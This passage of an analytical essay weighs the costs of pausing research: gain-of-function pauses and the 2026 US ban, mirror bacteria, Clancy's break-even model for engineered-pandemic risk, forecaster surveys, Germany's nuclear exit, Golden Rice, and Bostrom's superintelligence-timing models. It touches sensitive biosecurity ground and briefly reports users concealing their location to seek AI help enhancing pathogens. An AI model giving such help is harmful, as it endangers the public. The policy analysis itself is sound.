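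Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, replied that gain-of-function experiments had "done almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic and might start one by accident. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he also objected to the 2017 rule that researchers must show there is no safer way to answer their question. He argued that these experiments would always pass the test, because only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain could easily become transmissible. But he thought that knowing this about one strain was not very useful, because every strain in nature is different.

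Neither side can prove its case from the pause, because nobody knows what the 11 stopped projects would have found. But Lipsitch's objection does not apply to the MERS mouse work, which had an obvious use in testing drugs and vaccines. Inglesby distinguished the two kinds of research within weeks, which suggests that people can sometimes separate protective work from dangerous work, at least if someone listens to the researchers and can grant exemptions.

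NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017. Under the new framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would review proposals for research expected to create especially dangerous pathogens. Collins did not consider this a very significant change, because NIH had been approving some of the research case by case throughout the pause.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In 2024, the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.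 Officials released the replacement in July 2026, almost eleven months late.

NIH suspended grants without waiting for the new rules. Its infectious disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous, then removed those its staff judged were not. NIH's leaders called this judgment inappropriate and ordered a pause on the full list, according to an agency statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

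As a result, NIH suspended a lot of research that few people would consider a pandemic risk. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 suspended awards. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. *Science* reported in 2026 that some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

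In the summer of 2025, NIH suspended research projects that included work on tuberculosis, and 40 projects were still on hold more than a year later. The American Society for Microbiology wrote in 2025 that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. The society represents many of the affected scientists, so it has reason to stress the harm, and much of the tuberculosis work was basic research that might not have led to a treatment for years. Even so, these projects are the best evidence that a research pause can stop defensive work for more than a few months.

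*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the pause with a permanent ban on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy covers any pathogen or biological toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. Research counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, including making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatments, and recreating an extinct one. If the risk is less clear, an independent board will review the project before an agency can fund it.

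The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures. But a study of how easily tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug might produce one of the seven results, even though doctors need to know the answer. A footnote says only that reviewers should weigh the contribution to countermeasures against the possible harm. The rules leave a lot to the reviewers' judgment, and scientists who fail to report dangerous work risk losing federal life-science funding for up to five years.

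The board is supposed to finish ordinary reviews within 90 days where practicable. Research needed in a declared emergency can get an urgent review, which is supposed to take no more than 30 days. If cases in an epidemic doubled every week, there would be almost 20 times as many after 30 days.

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, argues that an independent board is better because agencies should not judge the safety of their own projects. That was a weakness of earlier oversight. But Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could interpret the new policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit useful research (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,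 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Agencies had until late October 2026 to set up the board and until November to issue detailed guidance. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that work NIH flagged in 2025 stays suspended until both are in place.

### Mirror life

The 2026 policy also bans funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

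In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless new evidence showed they would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had previously worked toward building a mirror cell. The immune system recognizes many germs by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes that help it process natural proteins generally cannot cut mirror ones. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants without triggering many of the usual defenses. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and other predators might have trouble digesting them.

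The scientists estimated that the technology was at least a decade away and would be expensive to develop. They wanted to stop early because a mirror bacterium that established itself in the wild might be impossible to remove. Doctors might be able to treat some infected people with antibiotics, but no one could treat every wild animal and plant. This case is unusually well suited to early control because the danger follows from the organism's defining feature and no industry yet depends on making mirror organisms.

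Others consider a ban premature, according to *Science*. The evidence is necessarily indirect, and mirror bacteria might grow poorly because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but they could not fully confirm the danger without creating mirror bacteria.

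Deciding which research on mirror molecules should continue is harder. These molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2021, for example, American regulators approved difelikefalin, which is made of four mirror-image amino acids and treats itching in people on dialysis. The 2024 warning did not recommend stopping such work.

The main dispute is over whether researchers should work toward a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make large mirror proteins that are difficult to produce chemically. It would also be an important step toward a mirror cell, so some scientists want to restrict research before anyone builds one. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror molecules. Both sides can still agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium.

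The 2026 American policy names mirror organisms but not mirror molecules, so a mirror ribosome that cannot cause harm by itself probably falls outside the ban. Purely computational design also remains eligible for funding. The policy does not forbid privately funded scientists from creating a mirror organism, and as of September 2026 no government had passed a law against doing so.

### How the pauses differed

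| Restriction | What it stopped | Duration | What could continue | Known loss of defensive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | Most of molecular biology | None clearly identified |
| Gain-of-function pause | 21 projects on flu and coronaviruses | 38 months | Ten exempted projects and work without infectious virus | About two months of MERS mouse work, and briefly some flu monitoring |
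| Suspensions under the 2025 order | More than 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis | More than a year | Projects NIH did not flag | Research on tuberculosis and antibodies |
| Mirror life restrictions | Creation of mirror organisms | No end date | Research on mirror molecules | None clearly identified |

The length of a pause does not reliably predict how much harm it does. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years, but the most obviously defensive projects resumed within months because officials could exempt them. The 2025 suspensions have done more damage to defensive research in less time because NIH's leaders overruled staff who had tried to remove harmless projects from the list.

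The recombinant DNA moratorium caused little loss, partly because scientists stopped before they had any products, and a ban on mirror organisms has the same advantage. Established fields are harder to pause. Tuberculosis laboratories, for example, may lose trained staff if a grant stops, and they cannot immediately replace them when the money returns.

None of these measures came close to halting all of biology. The 2014 pause affected only 21 projects, but it interrupted preparations for MERS and flu monitoring. A halt to the whole field would stop far more defensive work. Officials would have to examine thousands of projects to decide which to exempt, and with enough exemptions the slowdown would become selective.

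## What a delay in science costs

The pauses in biology stopped a few dozen projects at a time. Clancy asks what the world would lose if all of science stopped for a year, and whether the added safety could justify that loss. He compares a history in which science continues as usual with one in which it halts for a year and then resumes. After the halt, discoveries come a year late, including those that would let a small group engineer a pandemic.

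He calls the period after that becomes possible the "time of perils", a phrase he uses only for biology. In his model, the danger jumps around 2038, and from then on everyone faces an additional yearly chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. The danger lasts until the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict it, for instance because AI has transformed the economy. A one-year pause delays the start of the danger but not its end, so people spend one year less in it. This assumption favors the pause because it leaves out any delay to defenses.

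### What a year of science is worth

To compare health, income and risk, Clancy puts them on one scale. The utility of a living person in year *t* is

u(t) = 2 + ln(yₜ/y₀),

where y₀ is today's average income and yₜ is average income in year *t*. A dead person has a utility of zero. At today's income, a healthy year of life is worth 2, and a 1 percent raise adds about 0.01. A healthy year is therefore worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year.

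Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by about 0.25 percent in all later years, once its results have spread. He credits science and technology together with 1 percentage point of yearly growth, then estimates how much of that a pause in science would remove. Inventions that draw directly on scientific papers account for about 30 percent of the value of new technology, and he assumes a pause would halve their contribution. Another 50 percent of the value depends on science indirectly and would fall by a fifth. These losses add up to a quarter of the 1 percentage point. He admits that the halving is a bit arbitrary. He also thinks a permanent halt would slow growth far more in the long run, because in a short pause people could turn to worthwhile ideas they had passed over.

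For health, he starts from global life expectancy, which has risen by about 0.34 years per calendar year for several decades. He credits half of that rise directly to science and the other half to economic growth. He also traces about an eighth of the growth half to science, which brings science's total share to about 56 percent. A year of science therefore adds about ten weeks to the average life.

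Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus, by contrast, would cross borders within weeks. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes beyond recognition, after which he counts neither the benefits nor the pandemic deaths. The chance that this has not happened is about 74 percent after 15 years, when the danger begins, but only 22 percent after 74 years, when the benefits reach the average person. The model therefore discounts the benefits much more heavily than the danger.

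### The break-even point

Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. The parent can stop science for a year, which would spare the child one year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are lost. If *U* is the utility of one life, the loss from a year of science is 2*dU*.

Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. Higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime utility by a proportion *x*, and longer life raises it by a proportion *y*. The parent should let science continue if

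2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (x + y)/2.

An income gain of 0.25 percent adds 0.0025 to a yearly utility of about 2, so *x* is about 0.125 percent. Ten extra weeks in a life of 72.8 years make *y* about 0.26 percent. The break-even value of *d* is then about 0.19 percent, which Clancy rounds to 0.2. Science is a net benefit if the added yearly mortality is lower than that.

The result depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, three lives are at stake and two of them benefit, so the break-even figure rises to about 0.26 percent. Looking further ahead strengthens the case for science, provided its benefits last.

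Clancy's full model tracks the world population year by year. In his preferred version, 130 million people are born every year whatever happens to science, and further gains in life expectancy become harder. The break-even in this version is 0.12 percent in his overview and about 0.13 percent in the detailed results. With today's population, 0.12 percent is nearly 10 million additional deaths a year, about as many as the COVID-19 pandemic caused in 2021. A simpler version, in which better health also leads to more births, has a break-even of about 0.15 percent.

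### What the forecasters expected

For the size of the danger, Clancy relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who had done well in earlier contests to predict near-term events, and 80 experts, of whom only 14 specialized in biological risk. They forecast, debated in teams and forecast again. These are the median final answers on whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period:

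| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

To turn these answers into a yearly death rate, Clancy first adjusts for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe transforms the world before a pandemic can happen. He then finds a jump in yearly risk that roughly fits the forecasts for 2030 and 2050. Finally, he assumes that pandemics killing 1 to 10 percent of humanity kill 2 percent on average, and that worse ones kill 20 percent unless they kill everyone.

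The superforecasters' estimates imply added mortality of 0.0021 percent a year, or about 170,000 deaths a year at today's population. The experts' estimates imply 0.0385 percent, or about 3.1 million deaths, which is still less than a third of the break-even. In the preferred model, a year of science is worth about 240 million healthy years of life using the superforecasters' figure and about 170 million using the experts'. These totals already allow for the chance that the world changes before the benefits arrive.

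The evidence that a time of perils is coming at all is weaker than these figures suggest. Both groups expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, but Clancy notes that most of the changes are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

### Why extinction changes the answer

The losses counted so far are the lives of a pandemic's victims and, in the parent's case, of their descendants over a generation or two. A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent whatever good the future holds after the world has changed beyond recognition. Clancy separately subtracts this loss, which is roughly the added chance of extinction multiplied by the value of that future.

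He measures the value of the future in years of the present world's total welfare. If the superforecasters are right about mortality, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years, or 11 days. They put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 625,000 for each year in the time of perils. Dividing 0.03 by that chance gives about 19,000, so a pause is worthwhile only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years like the present one. If the experts are right, a year of science is worth about eight days and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 4,375, so a pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 95 years.

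| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added mortality per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which a pause pays | about 19,000 years | about 95 years |

Many people who expect civilization to last another few centuries would therefore favor the pause if they accepted the experts' forecast and reject it if they accepted the superforecasters'. The answer changes because the two groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of about 140. Their mortality forecasts also differ, by a factor of about 18, but that difference does not affect the answer.

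The extinction forecasts are also the least reliable. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams explains that the organizers kept the question about extinction from an engineered pathogen out of the main tournament because debating it might generate dangerous ideas. They asked it only in surveys before and after the tournament. All 14 biosecurity experts answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second, which Clancy uses. Those seven gave a median estimate of 1 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.01 percent for the superforecasters. The case for pausing science based on these forecasts therefore depends on seven people who never had to defend their estimates to the superforecasters.

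Those people may not represent their field either. Eight of the 14 biosecurity experts were graduate students. The organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that 42 percent of the tournament's 80 experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which such risks are a major concern. People who already fear extinction are more likely to study it, so recruiting this way could raise the estimates. But it also brings in people who have thought about the problem longer.

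### Which group to believe

Clancy thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that the tournament participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments best, tended to expect less danger. Among the experts, the best fifth of predictors put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1 percent, and the worst fifth put it at 32 percent.

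He also suspects that some participants were generally pessimistic. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01 percent, although concern about AI should have little to do with that risk.

His third reason is the experts' track record. In a 2014 study, specialists estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one took place. Clancy acknowledges that this is slight evidence. Even if 2.75 was the right number to expect, there could easily have been only one attack by chance.

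Results from the tournament have since weakened the argument from track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters did worse than AI specialists on AI, giving the progress that occurred on four tests an average chance of 9.7 percent, compared with the specialists' 24.6 percent. That error also matters for biology, because AI could help people without laboratory experience make a virus.

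### If the danger has arrived, or science can end it

A pause helps only if it delays the danger. Clancy considers the possibility that the necessary discoveries are already in the scientific literature, and that people who want to misuse them are only waiting for AI good enough to guide them. Stopping academic science would then give up its benefits without delaying the danger, so science would be worth continuing however dangerous the world becomes. Clancy thinks this scenario is as likely as not if the experts are right about the scale of the danger.

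Events in 2026 make it more plausible that a small group could cause a pandemic, though they don't prove that one now can. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists have shown AI can produce novel viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) says Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Both reports concern a capability that comes largely from AI companies, so halting university biology would not stop it.

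The exact date when the time of perils begins matters less if a pause can still delay it. If it would begin next year without a pause and the year after with one, the break-even in Clancy's simpler model falls only from 0.15 to 0.13 percent.

Science might also make the time of perils less dangerous. Clancy first assumes that an extra year's worth of better science cuts the danger by 0.26 percent, about as much as a normal year of science cuts deaths from other causes. This hardly changes the results. To reduce the overall chance of extinction, the extra science would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2 percent, because the time of perils lasts 50 years on average in the model and starting it a year early adds about a fiftieth to the time people spend in it.

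Shortening the dangerous period would do much more. Spending by the US National Institutes of Health roughly follows how many people each disease kills, and its infectious disease institute grew rapidly in response to AIDS and again when officials feared bioterrorism. In 2020, about one in twenty new scientific papers concerned COVID-19. Clancy infers that researchers would also respond quickly to engineered pandemics. After he adjusts for the chance that AI transforms the world first, the experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of such a pandemic falls from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent afterwards. If science causes that decline, faster science would shorten the period of higher risk.

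Faster science could also help defenders stay ahead of small groups of attackers. Suppose governments and large companies can use a new technology *T* years before small groups can afford it, and the stock of technologies grows at an annual rate *g*. Clancy shows that the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)ᵀ. With a lag of 20 years, raising growth from 2 to 3 percent a year increases the ratio by about a fifth. However, the formula counts every large organization as a defender, and some are not, such as the Soviet biological weapons program. AI could also reduce the advantage by giving small groups earlier access to new technology.

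Clancy guesses that the experts have a 25 percent chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50 percent chance that a pause could still matter, and a 50 percent chance that science cannot end the danger sooner. Multiplying these guesses gives a rough 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He chooses not to weigh that 6 percent against the value of the future, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience.

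Multiplying the experts' extinction risk by 6 percent gives about 1 in 70,000 for the year, so a pause would be worthwhile if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years like the present. This calculation omits the equally likely case in which faster science lowers the risk, which could cancel much of the effect. Clancy recommends using separate policies to speed up science and to lower risk, much as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidizing clean energy.

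### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts attribute more of the danger to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

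Five times the risk is not enough by itself to overturn Clancy's result, because a death toll of 100,000 is only about 0.001 percent of humanity. The extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk would reach his break-even of 0.12 percent only if the average epidemic killed a tenth of the world's population. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is 0.00015 percent of the world's population, far below even the superforecasters' figure, although the estimate is higher if AI also helps attackers discover new viruses.

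Safeguards could remove most of the increase. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered that estimate to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would not require slowing science as a whole.

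In a trial of practical skills, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of those with access to AI finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. Forecasters who learned of this cut their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. But the AI models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and AI has since advanced so much that the results are a poor guide to the help available in late 2026. The same forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

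The most recent survey on the worst outcomes is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. Spread evenly over the years, 10 percent is about 0.14 percent a year. If such a catastrophe killed 20 percent of people on average, as Clancy assumes for pandemics of that size, the added mortality would be about 0.03 percent a year. That is close to the biosecurity experts' 2022 figure and still well below the break-even, although the survey covers all AI-related catastrophes, not only pandemics.

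Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. That is about 0.07 percent a year, three times the figure Clancy derives from the biosecurity experts. But the Metaculus estimate covers all causes, and Clancy's calculation should include only the risk that a pause in science would postpone.

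Faster AI progress also affects the benefits of science. Clancy's 2 percent yearly chance that the world changes beyond recognition includes 1.6 percent for transformative AI, which now looks low given how far AI has exceeded the tournament's forecasts. If the total were 5 percent, the present world would have only a 2 percent chance of lasting the 74 years it takes for the average person to benefit from a discovery. In his simpler model, the break-even would then fall from 0.15 to about 0.014 percent, which is below the experts' mortality forecast but still above the superforecasters'. This is the most serious way recent events weaken his case for faster science. But it also weakens the case for a pause, because if AI transforms the world that soon, AI rather than academic biology may determine when the danger arrives.

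### Germany's nuclear exit

Clancy estimates the cost of a hypothetical pause, but economists have also measured what people lost when governments gave up or delayed a particular technology. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors within months and scheduled the rest to close. The last three shut down in April 2023.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effect of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how much each power plant would produce under given conditions, such as electricity demand and fuel prices. They then simulated the same years with the closed reactors still running and compared the results with what actually happened. They found that coal-fired plants and imports had replaced most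 of the lost nuclear power, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

Their 2019 working paper puts the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths. This implies a value of roughly $8 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total considerably. The version published in 2022 puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In both versions, the cost far exceeds the estimated savings to Germany from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

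Supporters of the exit can argue that closing the reactors encouraged investment in wind and solar power. If so, Germany would have had less renewable energy had it kept the reactors, and the closures caused less additional coal burning than the simulation suggests. Nuclear disasters are also so rare that their cost is hard to estimate. Jarvis and colleagues reply that people would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the exit's benefits to exceed its costs. The number of deaths from coal is also an estimate, but researchers have far more evidence about air pollution than about reactor accidents.

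### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack this vitamin can go blind and are more likely to die of infections. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, but for two decades no country let farmers grow it commercially.

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the harm done by the delay in approving golden rice in India. They treated approval as an investment that a government can postpone but not fully undo, so it may be sensible to wait for more information even if the expected benefits exceed the costs. They calculated that the perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year to justify waiting for a decade. They also estimated that Indians had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in the meantime, and attributed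 the delay to the influence of the rice's opponents.

The main dispute is over whether there was a finished crop to approve. The first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, and scientists announced a much richer one only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because breeders had not produced varieties that yielded as well as those farmers already grew. In 2017, Indian scientists reported that the added DNA in one version had stunted the plant by disrupting a gene it needed. The writer Ed Regis blames regulation instead, arguing that strict rules on field trials slowed the work of finding and fixing such problems.

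If Stone and Glover are right, opponents caused only part of the loss, and earlier approval would have saved far fewer lives than Wesseler and Zilberman's figure implies. The benefit of the rice is also uncertain. Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated in 2006 that it could save India about 200,000 healthy years of life annually on pessimistic assumptions and nearly 1.4 million on optimistic ones. The difference depended largely on how many people ate the rice and how much vitamin A their bodies got from it. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

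### Why single cases do not add up to all of science

Economists tend to study delays that look costly in hindsight, so multiplying losses like these by the number of technologies that a broad slowdown would delay would probably overstate its cost. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Doctors elsewhere prescribed it to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. An average based only on nuclear power and Golden Rice would leave out cases like this, as well as the many research projects that come to nothing. Clancy's method avoids this problem because it starts from the growth in income and life expectancy that all of science has produced, failures included.

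The losses from separate delays also overlap. Children who lack vitamin A can get it from capsules or other enriched foods, so an estimate of the deaths from delaying Golden Rice depends on how widely people are assumed to use those alternatives. If several remedies for the same deficiency were late, adding up the separate estimates could count the same deaths more than once. The total could also understate the loss from a halt to all research, because people can often turn to another technology when one is late, but a halt would delay the alternatives too.

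The German reactors were already running, so closing them affected the air within hours, and Jarvis and colleagues could measure the result. A pause in basic research would have its main effects decades later, mixed in with everything else that had changed by then, and economists might never be able to identify who had died because of it. Clancy therefore has to rely on patents, past growth and assumed lags. His figure of 240 million healthy years of life answers a broader question than the German estimate but is much less certain.

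Finally, each case covers the dangers of only one technology. Neither keeping a German reactor open nor planting Golden Rice makes an engineered pandemic more likely. Both cases show that excessive caution can kill people, but a government could correct either mistake without speeding up research on dangerous viruses.

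## What delaying superintelligence would cost

Clancy's conclusion about pausing science changed with the value he assigned to the future. Estimates of what people would lose by delaying superintelligence depend even more on whose lives count, as two papers by Bostrom illustrate.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. It puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. If each star could support ten billion people, a century's delay would lose about 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ per second.

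Bostrom concluded that safety should come first, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, not just the earliest ones that a delay would prevent. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, 1 percent of that future would be ten million years. By this reasoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

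Nearly all the lives in this calculation belong to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so failing to create someone is no loss. Extinction in 2003 would still have taken an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people. Bostrom thought that someone with this view should treat extinction as a very serious danger, though not one that outweighs everything else. He added that speed would matter too if people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to weigh the risk that they die of old age first against the risk of extinction.

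### Comparing life expectancies

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), attempts that comparison for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could find ways to prevent most of these deaths. He therefore likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

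His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Let L₀ be the average remaining life expectancy without it, L₁ the life expectancy after a successful launch, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people (1 − p)L₁ more years on average, and never launching gives them L₀. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p)L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

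Bostrom sets L₀, the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, at 40. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence made that the average number of years left (L₁), the limit on *p*, the chance of dying from superintelligence, would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life with superintelligence were also twice as good, each of those 60 years would count double and the limit would rise to about 67 percent.

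The 97 percent figure holds only if people care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls to about 44 percent.

### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's next model, everyone has a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after it. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a constant rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, life expectancy is

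E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it, the chance that it succeeds, and life expectancy afterward. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 percent. On these assumptions, the best launch date for existing people is when the chance that everyone dies has fallen to p*, which takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. Another year of research would then raise the chance of success from about 81 to 83 percent, but each person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year.

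Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. With safety progress still at 10 percent a year, the best delays are:

| What the model includes | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
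| All of these, and extra years losing value as life gets longer | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries a successful launch would add. A better life after the launch shortens it, because people who wait live worse lives in the meantime. The last row reflects ordinary caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

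The pace of safety research matters at least as much. In the simplest version of the model, with an initial risk of 50 percent, it is best to launch at once if research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, because waiting achieves little. If research removes 50 percent a year, the best delay is 3.9 years, and at 90 percent it is 1.7 years. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but moderate progress.

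The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan, but 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. The rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. If it still averaged only 1 percent during the wait, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 8 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent, that would take about 17 years, instead of 9.4 years at the 2.5 percent death rate.

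People of different ages should also want different launch dates because their death rates differ. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would do best with a launch once the risk had fallen to about 48 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. A person who thinks life after about 70 adds little value would want a much longer delay, but Bostrom suspects this view comes from the poor health that now accompanies old age.

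### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

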